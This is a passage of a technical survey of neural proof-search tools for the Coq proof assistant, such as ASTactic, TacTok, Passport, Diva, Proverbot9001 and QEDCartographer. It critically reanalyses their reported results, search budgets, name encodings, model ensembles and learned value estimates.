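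The ten-minute limit had much less effect. If one search in 180 had run for the full ten minutes, those searches alone would have brought the average to about 3.3 seconds. That average may cover only the successful searches, but a failed search would also reach 300 tactics before ten minutes unless its tactics took two seconds or more each. Results from *Passport*, which used the same search and time limit, support this. Its successful proofs took 2.9 seconds on average and at most 86.6 seconds, so a two-minute limit would have given the same score. Allowing ASTactic an hour per theorem would probably have helped very little unless the limit of 300 tactics was also raised.

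### Was the tree worth the trouble?

Rute (2020) was doubtful about ASTactic in *Paper*, a discussion in the chat archive of the community around Lean, another proof assistant. Rute, who later helped to develop competing designs, compared ASTactic with DeepHOL, a prover for the proof assistant HOL Light. DeepHOL first selects a tactic and then ranks the premises it could take as arguments. ASTactic can fill in more kinds of argument, such as the place to rewrite, but Rute found the two ideas otherwise similar. Rute called ASTactic's grammar "really flat", mostly a list of tactics with a few options each, and said a designer could get much the same effect by treating "rewrite the goal" and "rewrite a hypothesis" as two separate tactics.

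The derivation of `rewrite IHa'` supports this. The first and fourth of its five steps largely determine the tactic, and DeepHOL makes those two choices too. Rute also pointed out that Yang and Deng had not tested a version without the GRU, so nobody could tell whether it helped, and wondered how ASTactic chose its 10 premises from the environment. Rute thought the ideas were promising but not yet worth the added complexity.

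Proverbot9001, described in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues, 2019), gave some support to this view. It predicts a tactic name and at most one argument instead of building a tree. One network ranks tactic names from a few hand-picked features: the previous tactic, the first symbol of the goal, the hypothesis most similar to the goal, and how similar the two are. Another scores possible arguments, and the program multiplies the two scores. Where it can, Proverbot9001 also splits compound tactics from human proofs into simple ones so that it can learn from them.

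Proverbot9001 proved 97 of 501 theorems from CompCert, nearly four times as many as ASTactic. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran ASTactic both with its original training and with training on the same CompCert files as Proverbot9001, and reported the better result. ASTactic proved only three theorems that Proverbot9001 missed. This is good evidence that a prover could do well without a tree decoder, at least on CompCert. It doesn't show that the decoder limited ASTactic's results, because the two systems also differed in their inputs, training examples and search. For example, Proverbot9001 kept only three candidates per state, but it abandoned any state at least as hard as an earlier one, whereas ASTactic checked only for exact repeats.

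Later designs moved further from ASTactic's grammar. The main model in *Graph2Tac* picks a template such as `rewrite _ in _` and fills each gap with a local or global name, which is close to the flat list that Rute had in mind. Rute had expected provers to need tree-building once they had to supply whole expressions as arguments. Less than a year later, Han, Rute and colleagues had a language model write Lean tactics, including such expressions, as ordinary text, and Lean rejected the ones that didn't parse.

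## Did TacTok and Passport gain by giving the model more to read?

ASTactic chooses each tactic from the current proof state alone, and nearly all the names in that state have been removed. TacTok, from 2020, adds the proof written so far, and Passport, from 2022, adds the names. Both keep ASTactic's tactic grammar and depth-first search. Even so, the differences in score may reflect more than the added information, because TacTok searches twice for each theorem and Passport was compared with a weaker copy of ASTactic than the original.

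### The proof written so far

Someone writing a Coq proof looks at Coq's latest output and remembers the script so far. *TacTok* (Brun, First and Guha, 2020) therefore gave its model both.

The script is logically redundant because Coq's response to a tactic depends on the current state, however the proof got there. A model that interpreted the state perfectly would not need the history. But ASTactic is far from doing that, and it is trained to predict what a person did next. People have habits, such as calling `simpl` soon after `induction`, and the script makes these easier to detect. The script also contains names that ASTactic's encoding of the state leaves out, such as the lemma in the last `rewrite`.

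TacTok turns the script into a vector with a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a relative of the GRU in ASTactic's decoder. In the simplest network of this family, each item of a sequence updates a running summary:

```
h_{i+1} = W_r r_i + W_h h_i + b
```

Here r_i is the vector of the i-th item, h_i is the summary of everything before it, and training sets W_r, W_h and b. An LSTM, like a GRU, adds gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. A bidirectional network also reads the sequence backwards and uses both summaries. The decoder receives the result, joined to the vector of the goal, at every step. TacTok trains on the same human steps as ASTactic, but its input also includes the script before each step.

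TacTok consists of two models, Tac and Tok. According to First (2023), in *Automating the Formal Verification of Software*, a dissertation that includes the TacTok work, Tac reads the common built-in tactics in the script and skips custom tactics and obscure arguments, while Tok reads every token except punctuation. Tac looks back three tactics, and Tok looks back 30 tokens. After a search runs `simpl` in the successor case of the associativity proof, for example, Tac reads `induction reflexivity simpl` and Tok reads `intros induction a reflexivity simpl`.

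Researchers train and run TacTok's two models separately, and *The TacTok automated Coq proof script synthesis tool* explains how to train and test Tok by itself. A theorem counts as proved by TacTok if either model proves it.

### Two searches against one

These are the results on 10,782 theorems from 26 projects, with three simpler methods that Brun and colleagues built for comparison:

| Method | What it reads | Searches per theorem | Theorems proved | Success rate |
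|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TacTok | state and script | 2 | 1,388 | 12.9% |
| ASTactic | state | 1 | 1,322 | 12.3% |
| Tok | state and all script tokens | 1 | 1,166 | 10.8% |
| Tac | state and recent tactics | 1 | 1,108 | 10.3% |
| SeqOnly | script and theorem statement | 1 | 1,077 | 10.0% |
| WeightedGreedy | nothing | 1 | 1,049 | 9.7% |
| WeightedRandom | nothing | 1 | 671 | 6.2% |

TacTok proves 1,388 theorems, 66 more than ASTactic, but it runs two searches of up to ten minutes each, one with its Tok model and one with its Tac model, while ASTactic runs only one. Each model by itself proves fewer theorems than ASTactic. Both models prove 886 of the theorems, only Tok proves another 280, and only Tac proves the other 222. Tok proves more theorems than ASTactic on six of the 26 projects, never by more than five, and proves 38 fewer on coqrel.

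WeightedGreedy, a comparison missing from Yang and Deng's experiments, always suggests the most frequent tactics in the training proofs, in the same order, whatever the goal. With the same kind of search, this fixed list proves nearly 80% as many theorems as ASTactic, and only 59 fewer than Tac. Many of the theorems these tools prove can therefore be proved without reading the goal.

Giving the model more or less of the proof history would not have helped. For a later tool, First trained one group of models with windows of 0 to 30 previous tactics and another with windows of 0 to 30 previous tokens. A model with a window of zero is the same as ASTactic. The average model proved 1,064 theorems in the tactic group and 1,080 in the token group. The best model in each group proved 1,322, the same number as ASTactic.

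One likely reason more information could make a model worse is that the proof scripts it reads in training differ from those it reads during a search. Human scripts contain chained tactics, custom tactics and names chosen with `as`, none of which ASTactic's grammar can produce. During a search, the model instead reads its own output, which can be odd. One of TacTok's proofs uses `intro` six times where a person would write `intros` once. A model that has learned to rely on the script could easily choose the wrong tactic in such cases, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

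### Theorems that only TacTok proved

Brun and colleagues present TacTok as complementary to older tools rather than simply better, and the evidence for this is fairly good. TacTok proved 264 theorems that ASTactic missed, equal to 20% of ASTactic's total, while ASTactic proved 198 that TacTok missed. TacTok also proved 115 theorems that neither ASTactic nor CoqHammer could, and ASTactic proved 88 that neither TacTok nor CoqHammer could. The abstract of *TacTok* mentions new theorems in 24 of the 26 projects, which is the count when TacTok is compared with each older tool separately. It proved theorems that both older tools missed in 22 projects.

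One of the new theorems states that if two functions f and g agree on every number below n, then the product f(0) · f(1) · … · f(n − 1) equals the same product for g. Another states that if a is the n-th element of a list, it is still the n-th element after another list is added to the end. TacTok proved this one by using `induction` on the hypothesis that a is the n-th element, then `constructor` twice and `assumption`. According to First, TacTok made this choice because it combines the proof state with the proof script.

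A few new proofs can't establish that the extra input helped, because two separately trained copies of the same model also prove somewhat different theorems. Emily First and colleagues trained ten copies of Tac, changing only the order of the training examples, and together the copies proved 14.8% more theorems than the average copy. Adding a single Tac model to Tok increased the number of theorems proved by 19%. Changing how a model reads the proof script therefore seems to produce more variety in the theorems proved than retraining does.

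Running ASTactic alongside one of TacTok's two models, Tac or Tok, also appears to be a better use of two searches. At least one of those models must have proved half or more of the 264 theorems that ASTactic missed. Together with ASTactic, that model would therefore prove at least 1,322 + 132 = 1,454 theorems, compared with TacTok's 1,388. This suggests that the history is more useful in a model added to ASTactic than in models that replace it.

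### Putting the names back

Tac and Tok read the same nameless syntax trees as ASTactic. In Coq, leaving out the names loses a great deal, since even the natural numbers are an ordinary definition with a name. Passport restores three kinds of name:

- **Global definitions** are functions, types and theorems, such as `plus`.
- **Constructors** build the values of a type, as `S` does for natural numbers.
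- **Local variables** exist only inside a statement or proof, such as `n`.

Passport encodes names in three ways. The simplest marks each name with its kind and gives every common name its own code. A name is common if it occurs at least 200 times in the training data, which leaves 427 global definitions, 135 local variables and 26 constructors. The model can then learn, for example, that `hd` and `tl` usually stand for the head and tail of a list.

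To handle rare names, Passport also splits names into subwords. It starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and repeats this 4,096 times. The name `posnatMult`, for multiplication of positive natural numbers, becomes `pos`, `nat` and `Mult`. A small recurrent network combines the pieces into one vector. `Rplus`, which adds real numbers, now shares a piece with `plus`, so a model that has seen proofs about one may make better guesses about the other.

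The last encoding is the path, meaning the library, file and module that contain a definition. *Passport* gives the example of a theorem that x is absent from a list exactly when it differs from the first element and is absent from the rest. After `simpl`, the goal contains a mix of "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if". The tactic `intuition` handles these connectives well and finishes the proof. All four come from the module `Coq.Init.Logic`, so a model that reads paths has a direct clue that `intuition` may help.

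### What each encoding contributed

To separate the effects, the developers added the names to a version of Tok that had proved 967 theorems without them. The last two columns below come from applying the changes *Passport* reports to the counts in the first column.

| Names added to Tok | Kind and common names | Plus subwords | Plus paths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local variables | 972 | 1,043 | 972 |
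| Constructors | 1,046 | 1,004 | 1,151 |
| Global definitions | 1,117 | 999 | 1,219 |
| All three | 1,282 | 1,369 | 1,443 |

Local variables have no paths, so their last figure cannot change. Their gain of five theorems in the first column is too small to mean anything, because totals vary even between identical training runs. When the developers trained one version of Passport 20 times with the same code and data, the totals ranged from 1,256 to 1,294. They traced the variation to the hardware and the machine-learning software. Most of the other gains are much larger than this 38-theorem spread. Subwords lowered the total when the model had only constructors or only global definitions, perhaps because too few pieces recurred for it to learn what they meant.

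The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the result for the finished tool, which uses subwords and paths together. The finished tool proved 1,279 theorems on average over those 20 trainings, slightly fewer than the version with neither. If the charts all describe the same model, as their captions indicate, the best version had paths but no subwords, and adding subwords to it reduced the number of theorems proved by about 160. *Passport* concludes that all three encodings help, but its results support this for subwords and paths only when each is added alone, not when they are combined.

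The settings may also be tuned to these particular theorems. *Passport* trained on the training and validation projects together and chose settings such as the cutoff of 200 by their benchmark scores, so it seems to have used the test theorems to choose them. The scores rose and fell unevenly as the cutoff changed, so picking the cutoff with the highest score probably raised the result slightly by chance.

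### Which Passport, and compared with what?

The developers added the full set of encodings to three models and marked the new versions "+P". The counts below are out of the same 10,782 theorems.

| Model | In the TacTok experiments | Retrained for Passport | With names (+P) | Gain over retrained model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic | 1,322 | 1,066 | 1,370 | 29% |
| Tac | 1,108 | 980 | 1,116 | 14% |
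| Tok | 1,166 | 958 | 1,279 | 34% |
| All three pooled | 1,586 | 1,259 | 1,740 | 38% |

The six newer models together prove 1,820 theorems, 45% more than the three retrained models, but this compares six searches with three. The 38% figure is fairer because it compares three searches with three.

The larger problem, visible in the second column of numbers, is that every retrained model is weaker than its predecessor. The "ASTactic-like" copy proves 256 fewer theorems than the original. *Passport* used vectors half as long, but reports that this made no significant difference. The gains are much smaller when measured against the original models. Tok+P proves 10% more theorems than the original Tok, the three +P models together prove 10% more than the original three, and ASTactic+P beats the original ASTactic by only 48 theorems, or less than 4%.

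The developers still have a good case for using the retrained models as the baseline. They trained the baseline and the models with names using the same software and vector sizes, which is the right way to test whether names help. The gains of 136 to 321 theorems are also far larger than the variation between trainings. Tok+P proved 351 theorems whose human proofs have at least five tactics, compared with 239 for the baseline. Names therefore improved these models, but it is unclear how much they would improve a model as good as the original ASTactic.

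The version without history proves the most theorems in both columns of the comparison. The same is true among the +P models, where ASTactic+P proves 91 more theorems than Tok+P and 254 more than Tac+P.

Published figures for "Passport" do not all refer to the same model. The paper normally uses the name for Tok+P, which proved 1,279 theorems (11.9%), but the claim that Passport proves 29% more theorems than the best base tool refers to ASTactic+P. The conclusion of an earlier version of *Passport*, from 2022, reports 12.7% for a single model and describes this as a 38% improvement over its base model. The 12.7% fits ASTactic+P, but the 38% is the gain for three pooled models.

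*QEDCartographer*, which used a larger total of 12,161 theorems, later listed Tok at 9.6%, Tac at 9.8% and Passport at 12.5%. The Passport figure doesn't match ASTactic+P or Tok+P whether the total is 12,161 or 10,782, so it is best left out of comparisons.

### The 2026 rerun

Zhang and colleagues ran four of these models on all 27 test projects, with the same search limits as ASTactic's original test. They say their Passport is built on Tok, so it corresponds to Tok+P. The first column of counts gives the earlier results of the original ASTactic, Tac and Tok on 26 projects.

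| Model | 26 projects (10,782 theorems) | 27 projects (13,137 theorems) | Rate on 27 projects | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic | 1,322 | 1,595 | 12.1% | 273 |
| Passport (Tok+P) | 1,279 | 1,430 | 10.9% | 151 |
| Tok | 1,166 | 1,407 | 10.7% | 241 |
| Tac | 1,108 | 1,343 | 10.2% | 235 |

ASTactic, the oldest of the four and the one given the least input, ranks first. The new test set includes coq-library-undecidability, the project of 2,355 theorems that earlier papers left out, and this could have affected the ranking.

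Tac and Tok were already behind ASTactic on the other 26 projects. Passport was also behind on those projects, by 43 theorems compared with the original ASTactic. With the restored project included, the gap is 165. If the results on the 26 projects stayed the same, the restored project accounts for the other 122.

The restored project is a much less convincing explanation for the reversal of Passport's own result, in which Tok+P proved 213 more theorems than the ASTactic-like model. If the project explained the whole reversal, the ASTactic-like model would have had to prove 529 theorems there (22%), after proving about 10% of the theorems elsewhere. Yang and Deng's original total of about 1,600 suggests that ASTactic proved closer to 280 in that project. Most of the reversal must come from ASTactic being stronger than the ASTactic-like model.

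Comparing Passport with Tok is the most direct test of whether the names help, since the two differ in little else. Passport originally proved 321 more theorems than the retrained Tok and 113 more than the original. In the rerun it proved 23 more, which is less than the spread between repeated trainings of one model. Passport may still have a real advantage on the other 26 projects. If it kept its lead of 113 there, Tok proved 90 more theorems than Passport in coq-library-undecidability. That could happen if the project's names resemble names in the training data but go with different tactics, though checking this would require separate counts for the project.

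Zhang and colleagues did not include ASTactic+P, which reads names but no history and had the best score of any single finished model in *Passport*, so their results don't show whether names would improve the version of ASTactic that proved 1,595 theorems.

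## Why do 62 similar models prove so much more than one?

ASTactic alone proves 1,322 theorems, but ASTactic and TacTok's two models together prove 1,586, because each model finds some proofs that the others miss. In *Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification*, First and Brun (2022) trained 62 models of nearly the same design, ran a separate search with each one on every test theorem, and counted a theorem as proved if any model proved it. The combined prover, Diva, proves 2,338 of the 10,782 theorems, or 21.7%, although none of the 62 models alone proves more than ASTactic.

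Diva proves 68% more theorems than TacTok and 77% more than ASTactic. The paper's results table lists 842 and 908 extra theorems, but the differences between the totals are 950 and 1,016, which match the percentages. *QEDCartographer* reports 19.2% for Diva because it divides the same 2,338 proofs by a larger total of 12,161 theorems.

If 61 models fail to prove a theorem and one succeeds, Coq rejects the failed attempts and accepts the proof. An extra model with its own search can take more time, but it can't introduce a wrong proof or lower the total. Pooling models is riskier in most other uses of machine learning. If nine image classifiers label a photograph "dog" and a tenth labels it "wolf", a vote picks "dog" even if the tenth is right. Researchers can also train another model to decide which classifier to trust, a method called stacking, but that model can be wrong too.

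### Nine ways to vary a model

First and Brun started from Tac, one of TacTok's two models, and varied six settings:

- **Tactic depth** is the number of previous tactics the model reads. They tried 16 values from 0 to 30.
- **Token depth** is the same for the individual tokens of the script, with the same 16 values.
- **The learning rate** controls how much each training step changes the model. The seven values run from 0.03 down to 0.00000003, each a tenth of the one before.
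- **Embedding size** is the length of the vector for the script: 64, 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
- **The number of layers** in the network that reads the script runs from one to five.
- **Training order** is the order of the training examples, which they shuffled in ten ways.

The other three dimensions are the kinds of input: the proof state, the script, and the partial proof term that the tactics have built so far. ASTactic and TacTok do not read the term. Each model can include or omit the state and the term, and can read the script as tactics, as tokens or not at all. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or 11 without the one that omits all three. A model that doesn't read the state gets the theorem statement at the start, so that its input includes what it has to prove.

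These groups have 69 members but only 62 different models, because some models belong to more than one group. ASTactic, for example, is the model with a tactic depth of 0, the model with a token depth of 0, and the model that reads only the state.

### How much does each extra model add?

To compare the dimensions, First and Brun defined a diversity measure, d_k. It is the average share of the theorems that a k-th model adds to those already proved by k − 1 others:

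```
d_k = (U_k − U_{k−1}) / |T|
```

T is the set of theorems that at least one model in the group proves, and |T| is its size. U_k is the number of theorems that at least one of k models proves, averaged over every choice of k models from the group, and U_0 is 0.

Three invented models show how it works:

| Model | Theorems it proves | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5 |
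| C | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4 |

Together they prove ten theorems, so |T| = 10.

- One model proves (6 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 5 theorems on average, so d_1 = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.
- A and B together prove 7, A and C prove 9, and B and C prove 8. The average is 8, so d_2 = (8 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.3.
- All three prove 10, so d_3 = (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

The values always add up to 1, and they never rise as k grows. C is the weakest model but the best one to combine with A, since it adds three theorems while B adds only one. The measure averages over all choices, so it doesn't show which models to combine. First and Brun leave that problem to future work.

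The measure also has a weakness, because a group with some very poor models can score well. Suppose that A proves all ten theorems while B and C prove none. Then d_1, d_2 and d_3 are each one third, exactly as they would be if each model proved a different third of the theorems. The group scores as diverse as possible, yet together the three models prove no more theorems than A alone. It therefore helps to compare each pooled total with the best model as well as with the average one. The last column below makes that comparison, which First and Brun do not report.

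| What varies | Models | Proved together | Average model | Best model | Gain over average | Gain over best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inputs | 11 | 2,053 | 785 | 1,322 | 162% | 55% |
| Tactic depth | 16 | 1,858 | 1,064 | 1,322 | 75% | 41% |
| Token depth | 16 | 1,810 | 1,080 | 1,322 | 68% | 37% |
| Learning rate | 7 | 1,730 | 945 | 1,115 | 83% | 55% |
| Embedding size | 4 | 1,496 | 1,100 | 1,134 | 36% | 32% |
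| Layers | 5 | 1,476 | 1,109 | 1,158 | 33% | 27% |
| Training order | 10 | 1,232 | 1,073 | 1,098 | 15% | 12% |

Varying the inputs gives the highest total by either comparison, but the gain of 162% is so large in good part because some of the models are very weak. The weakest proves only 257 theorems. We can infer that it reads the state and the partial proof term, because adding the script's tactics to the input of the model that reads those two yields 345 new theorems, which First and Brun give as 134.2% of that model's total. ASTactic reads the state alone and proves 1,322, so adding the proof term cut the number of theorems proved by about 80%. The term can still be useful in a pool, since a model that reads the state, the tactics and the term proves 89 theorems that Tac misses, although it proves at most 602 in all.

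Among the 16 models that differ in tactic depth, one chosen at random proves on average 57.3% of the group's 1,858 theorems (d_1 = 0.573), and a second adds 13.8% (d_2 = 0.138). Together the two prove 71.1%, or about 1,321 theorems. ASTactic proves 1,322 with a single search, so pooling a few average models may only make up for not having picked the best one.

The benefit of adding models also shrinks quickly as the pool grows. The 11 models with different inputs prove 2,053 of Diva's 2,338 theorems, and the other 51 add only 285. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gpass*, report better results than Diva's with a sixth as many sets of model parameters, which would be about ten. They chose the sets based on how the loss was changing during training. But Gpass also processes the script and the goal in a new way, so the better choice of models may explain only part of its advantage.

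The dimensions may rank differently for other provers. In *ProofCoop*, Kaufman, First and colleagues (2026) tried varying the learning rate of Proverbot9001's models. Rates ten times higher or lower than usual did not produce working models, and smaller changes produced hardly any variety. Training the models on different projects worked much better.

### Letting the models take turns

Running 62 searches one after another can be very slow, since many may fail before one succeeds. First and Brun therefore developed model interrupts, in which each model searches for a fixed time, such as one second. If it hasn't found a proof by then, Diva stores its partial script and moves on to the next model. After all the models have had a turn, each one continues where it stopped, until it has used its ten minutes.

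Suppose the first two of three models would each search for ten minutes and fail, while the third would find a proof in 0.8 seconds. Running each model to completion before starting the next would take just over 20 minutes. Diva runs the models in one-second turns, so it would find the proof after 2.8 seconds.

Turns can also make a proof slower to find. If the first of 62 models needs 50 seconds and all the others fail, Diva would finish in 50 seconds without interrupts. With one-second turns, it first has to complete 49 rounds of 62 seconds each, so the proof takes about 51 minutes. First and Brun also tested a scheme that interrupts each model only once, after a short first turn, and later gives it all its remaining time. With a first turn of five seconds, this proof would take about six minutes.

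In practice most successful searches are short, so frequent turns work best:

| Method | Average time per proved theorem |
|---|---:|
| One model after another | 685.5 s |
| One first turn of 5 s, then the rest | 44.7 s |
| Repeated turns of 1 s | 17.2 s |

The reported 40-fold speed-up is the ratio of two average times, 685.5 and 17.2 seconds. It compares Diva with a slower way of running Diva, not with an earlier tool. Yang and Deng's average for ASTactic was 3.3 seconds. Both Diva averages cover only the theorems that Diva proves. On the other 78%, every model still runs until it reaches its limits, so interrupts save no time.

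These times also exclude training. In the *Diva* code repository, a user trains and tests each model with separate commands. ASTactic took a few days to train on one graphics card, so training 62 models on the same card would take roughly half a year.

### Better models, or just more searches?

Diva runs 62 searches per theorem, while ASTactic runs one and TacTok two. At ten minutes each, Diva's searches can take up to 10 hours and 20 minutes. If each search also keeps ASTactic's limit of 300 tactics, Diva can try 18,600 tactics per theorem. First and Brun argue that Diva's improvement is "due entirely to the use of model diversity" because all three tools use the same search mechanism, but a shared mechanism doesn't rule out an effect from the extra searches.

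Even the individual searches may differ. First and Brun give a depth limit of 5, which First repeats in the dissertation, while Yang and Deng give 50 for ASTactic. The 5 is almost certainly a misprint. Yang and Deng report that the proofs ASTactic found average 6.0 steps, so a limit of 5 would have ruled out many of them. TacTok's proof about the n-th element of a list, described in the previous section, uses seven tactics before it starts the induction. Diva contains TacTok's models and proves every theorem that TacTok proves, including this one.

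A fair test of the claim would give one model the same total time and number of tactics as the 62 models combined. There are at least two ways to do this, and First and Brun report neither. ASTactic could continue a single search for 620 minutes and 18,600 tactics, or it could run 62 times with some random variation in the order in which it tries tactics. The second test would be more informative because it would show how many more theorems a prover can prove by varying its search, without adding models.

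Running ASTactic's search 62 times would prove nearly the same 1,322 theorems each time, because the model always gives the same ranking for the same state and its only random choice is which variable to use in `simple induction`.

A longer search might not help much either, because a depth-first search can get stuck below a bad early choice. In the earlier example with a beam width of 20, the program runs 221 tactics before it gets out of the bad branch. It has to run 2,221 if the branch is one level deeper and 22,221 if the branch is two levels deeper. A budget of 18,600 tactics therefore gets the program out of a branch only one level deeper than a budget of 300 does. A different model that happens to rank the right tactic first avoids the bad branch.

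This supports First and Brun's emphasis on diversity, as do some of their own results. The ten models with different training orders had ten searches between them but proved only 1,232 theorems, fewer than ASTactic proved with one search. The seven models with different learning rates proved 1,730, and the four with different embedding sizes proved 1,496. Neither group includes ASTactic, and both had fewer searches than the group of ten, so how much the searches differ matters more than how many there are.

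The extra hours don't explain the gain either. With one-second turns, Diva's average time per proved theorem was 17.2 seconds. If 3% of the proofs had taken more than ten minutes, the average would have been at least 18 seconds. So at least 97% of the 2,338 proofs, or about 2,270, took less than ten minutes in total, which is the time limit for ASTactic's single search. ASTactic usually reaches its limit of 300 tactics long before then, while Diva can spend the whole ten minutes trying new ones, so Diva mainly gets more fresh attempts rather than more time.

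The attempts may not have to come from models that have learned different things. The lowest learning rate is a thousandth of the one used for ASTactic, so a model trained at that rate has probably learned very little, and the weakest of the seven proves only 505 theorems. Such a model may contribute mainly by trying the tactics in an unusual order. An even simpler example is WeightedGreedy, the fixed list of common tactics that ignores the goal and uses no trained neural network. According to First, it proves 165 theorems that TacTok misses, so adding this one search to TacTok's two would increase the number of proofs by 12%.

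Kaufman and colleagues came closest to an equal-budget test. They trained five Proverbot9001 models, each on a different large project, and ran them on 500 theorems chosen at random from CoqGym's test set. Proverbot9001 normally keeps up to five candidates per state. These are the averages:

| Method | Theorems proved, out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| One model, width 5 | 74.2 |
| One model, width 10 | 96.6 |
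| Two models pooled, width 5 each | 98.8 |
| Five models pooled, width 5 each | 121.0 |

A second model adds 24.6 theorems. Doubling the width of a single model's search adds 22.4, about nine tenths as many, without training another model. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the pair still does slightly better, and conclude that pooling is a reasonable standard for comparison even though the resources may be unequal. The wider search may well have had the larger budget, since doubling the width can far more than double the number of states to explore.

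The result may not apply to Diva, because ASTactic already used a width of 20, and increasing the width to 25 lowered its score. It also doesn't cover larger pools, since Kaufman and colleagues found that searches with widths of 20 and 25 would take more than a week. On the full test set, their best single model proved 2,604 theorems. Adding four more models raised the total by 683 to 3,287, and adding another six raised it by 299 to 3,586.

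## What happens when only the search changes?

Diva uses a different model for each search, so its results can't show what the search contributes by itself. Three other sets of experiments come closer to isolating the search. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran Proverbot9001's predictor with several search widths and depths. QEDCartographer uses the same predictor but replaces the depth-first search. Zhang and colleagues changed only the order in which the search tries suggestions from ASTactic, Tac, Tok and Passport.

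### A search limited by depth

Proverbot9001 ranks its suggestions by multiplying a score for the tactic name by a score for the argument. The argument can be a hypothesis, a word from the goal, or a lemma from earlier in the same file. The program doesn't rescale the argument scores for each tactic, so a high-scoring argument can put a less likely tactic first. If `apply` scores 0.4 and its best argument scores 2, while `unfold` scores 0.3 and its best argument scores 5, `unfold` ranks higher, with 1.5 against 0.8.

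Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report that, in CompCert, the program's first suggestion matches the human step 28.7% of the time and one of its first three matches 38.9% of the time, so the search has to make up for the remaining cases.

ASTactic's search stops after 300 tactics or ten minutes. Proverbot9001's normal search instead keeps three candidates per state, goes six tactics deep, and stops when it has tried everything within those bounds. If no tactic splits the goal, that is at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 tactics. If the first choice is bad, the program tries at most 364 of them before trying its second. ASTactic may use up its 300 tactics before it reaches its second choice.

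Depth here means the length of the longest branch of the proof tree, not the length of the script. The associativity proof at the start has six tactics but a depth of five, because the `reflexivity` for the base case is on its own branch. The difference between the two lengths can be large in proofs with many cases. One CompCert theorem has a human proof of 25 commands, or 256 after splitting the compound tactics. Proverbot9001 proved it with 267 tactics, although no branch could be deeper than six.

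When the program backtracks, it also doesn't look for a second proof of a subgoal it has already closed. It can therefore miss a proof if closing that subgoal fills in a placeholder that another subgoal shares, but Sanchez-Stern and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in the proofs they worked on.

They then varied the width and depth without changing the predictor. The third column gives the largest possible number of tactics for a proof that never splits.

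| Width | Depth | Most tactics | Theorems proved, out of 501 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 6 | 126 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 | 70 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,092 | 97 |

With the same model, the number of theorems proved ranges from 26 to 97 depending on the search. The shape of the search matters as well as its size. A search with width 2 and depth 6 proves 11 more theorems than one with width 3 and depth 4, although both allow almost the same number of tactics.

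The search also makes up for some of the predictor's limits. Of the 97 theorems, 49 have human proofs with steps that Proverbot9001 can't write, so it found different proofs for them.

### Proverbot9001 on the CoqGym projects

These first results were all on CompCert. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also ran the CompCert-trained model on three projects that were not in its training data. It proved 91 of 514 theorems in a category theory library, 100 of 742 in a project about floating-point numbers, and 41 of 241 in zfc, which is one of CoqGym's test projects. The rates ranged from 13.5% to 17.7%, a little below the 19.4% for CompCert.

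For the full CoqGym comparison, the team trained on CoqGym's training projects but compiled the test projects itself with newer versions of Coq. According to the Proverbot9001 status page, most ran on Coq 8.11.0. Jordan-curve-theorem, goedel, UnifySL and tree-automata needed a version of 8.10, and PolTac needed 8.12.0. The page lists coqrel as the only failure, due to an internal error in Coq. Coq-library-undecidability, which TacTok's developers had left out, ran successfully. Zhang and colleagues later received results for all 27 projects, so the team presumably got coqrel working.

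*Proof Automation with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduces PALM, compares Proverbot9001 with Passport on 10,842 theorems that exist in all the necessary versions of Coq. Proverbot9001 proved 1,849 (17.1%) and Passport 1,561 (14.4%). Proverbot9001 also averaged less time per theorem, 31.8 seconds compared with 67.2 for Passport, with failures included. It proved 18% more theorems than Passport, a much smaller lead than its fourfold lead over ASTactic on CompCert. But Passport proved 131 more theorems in this test than when Zhang and colleagues ran it on all 13,137, so the two groups must have used different models or settings.

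### Estimating how much work is left

*QEDCartographer* uses the theorem n + 0 = n to show how a depth-first search gets stuck below a bad first choice. The predictor gives `intros` a probability of 52% and `induction n` 21%. After `intros`, it never suggests `induction n`, because the training proofs very rarely contain that sequence. The search must therefore exhaust everything below `intros` before it can try `induction n` as the first tactic.

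QEDCartographer adds a second model, which estimates how many tactics are still needed to finish a proof. It gives each goal s a value

```
V(s) = γ^steps(s)
```

where steps(s) is the number of tactics needed and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step from the end has a value of 0.9, and a goal five steps away has a value of 0.59. A goal that the program can't prove has a value of 0.

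The model learns these values by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results. The program usually receives a reward when it succeeds, but it finishes proofs so rarely that it would seldom receive one. Rewarding it for simplifying goals would provide more feedback but could teach it to choose unhelpful tactics. For example, the tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, which is as simple as a goal can be but usually impossible to prove.

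QEDCartographer instead gets its feedback from the way a proof splits into subgoals. If a tactic a leaves subgoals s_1 to s_k, the new value of the original goal is

```
V'(s) = max over a of ( γ · V(s_1) · V(s_2) · ... · V(s_k) )
```

Multiplying the values of subgoals adds up the steps they need. Suppose `induction n` leaves a base case that needs one more step and a successor case that needs four. Their values are 0.9 and 0.656, and the product is 0.590, or 0.9^5, which corresponds to five steps. Multiplying by γ adds the step for `induction n` itself, so the original goal has a value of 0.531 and is six steps from the end.

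If a tactic closes the goal, no subgoal values are left to multiply, so the value is γ. Closing any subgoal therefore gives the model useful feedback, even if the program never proves the whole theorem. Creating and proving easy subgoals can't raise a value, because each one multiplies it by a number below 1.

Training goes through these steps:

1. The developers take every subgoal in the human training proofs as a separate exercise. They remove those whose human proof includes a tactic that the predictor would not suggest, and keep only those with proofs of three to five steps. This leaves 15,005.
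2. A neural network turns the text of each subgoal into a vector. It learns to do this by compressing the text and then reconstructing it.
3. The value model first learns to predict γ^n for a subgoal with a human proof of n steps.
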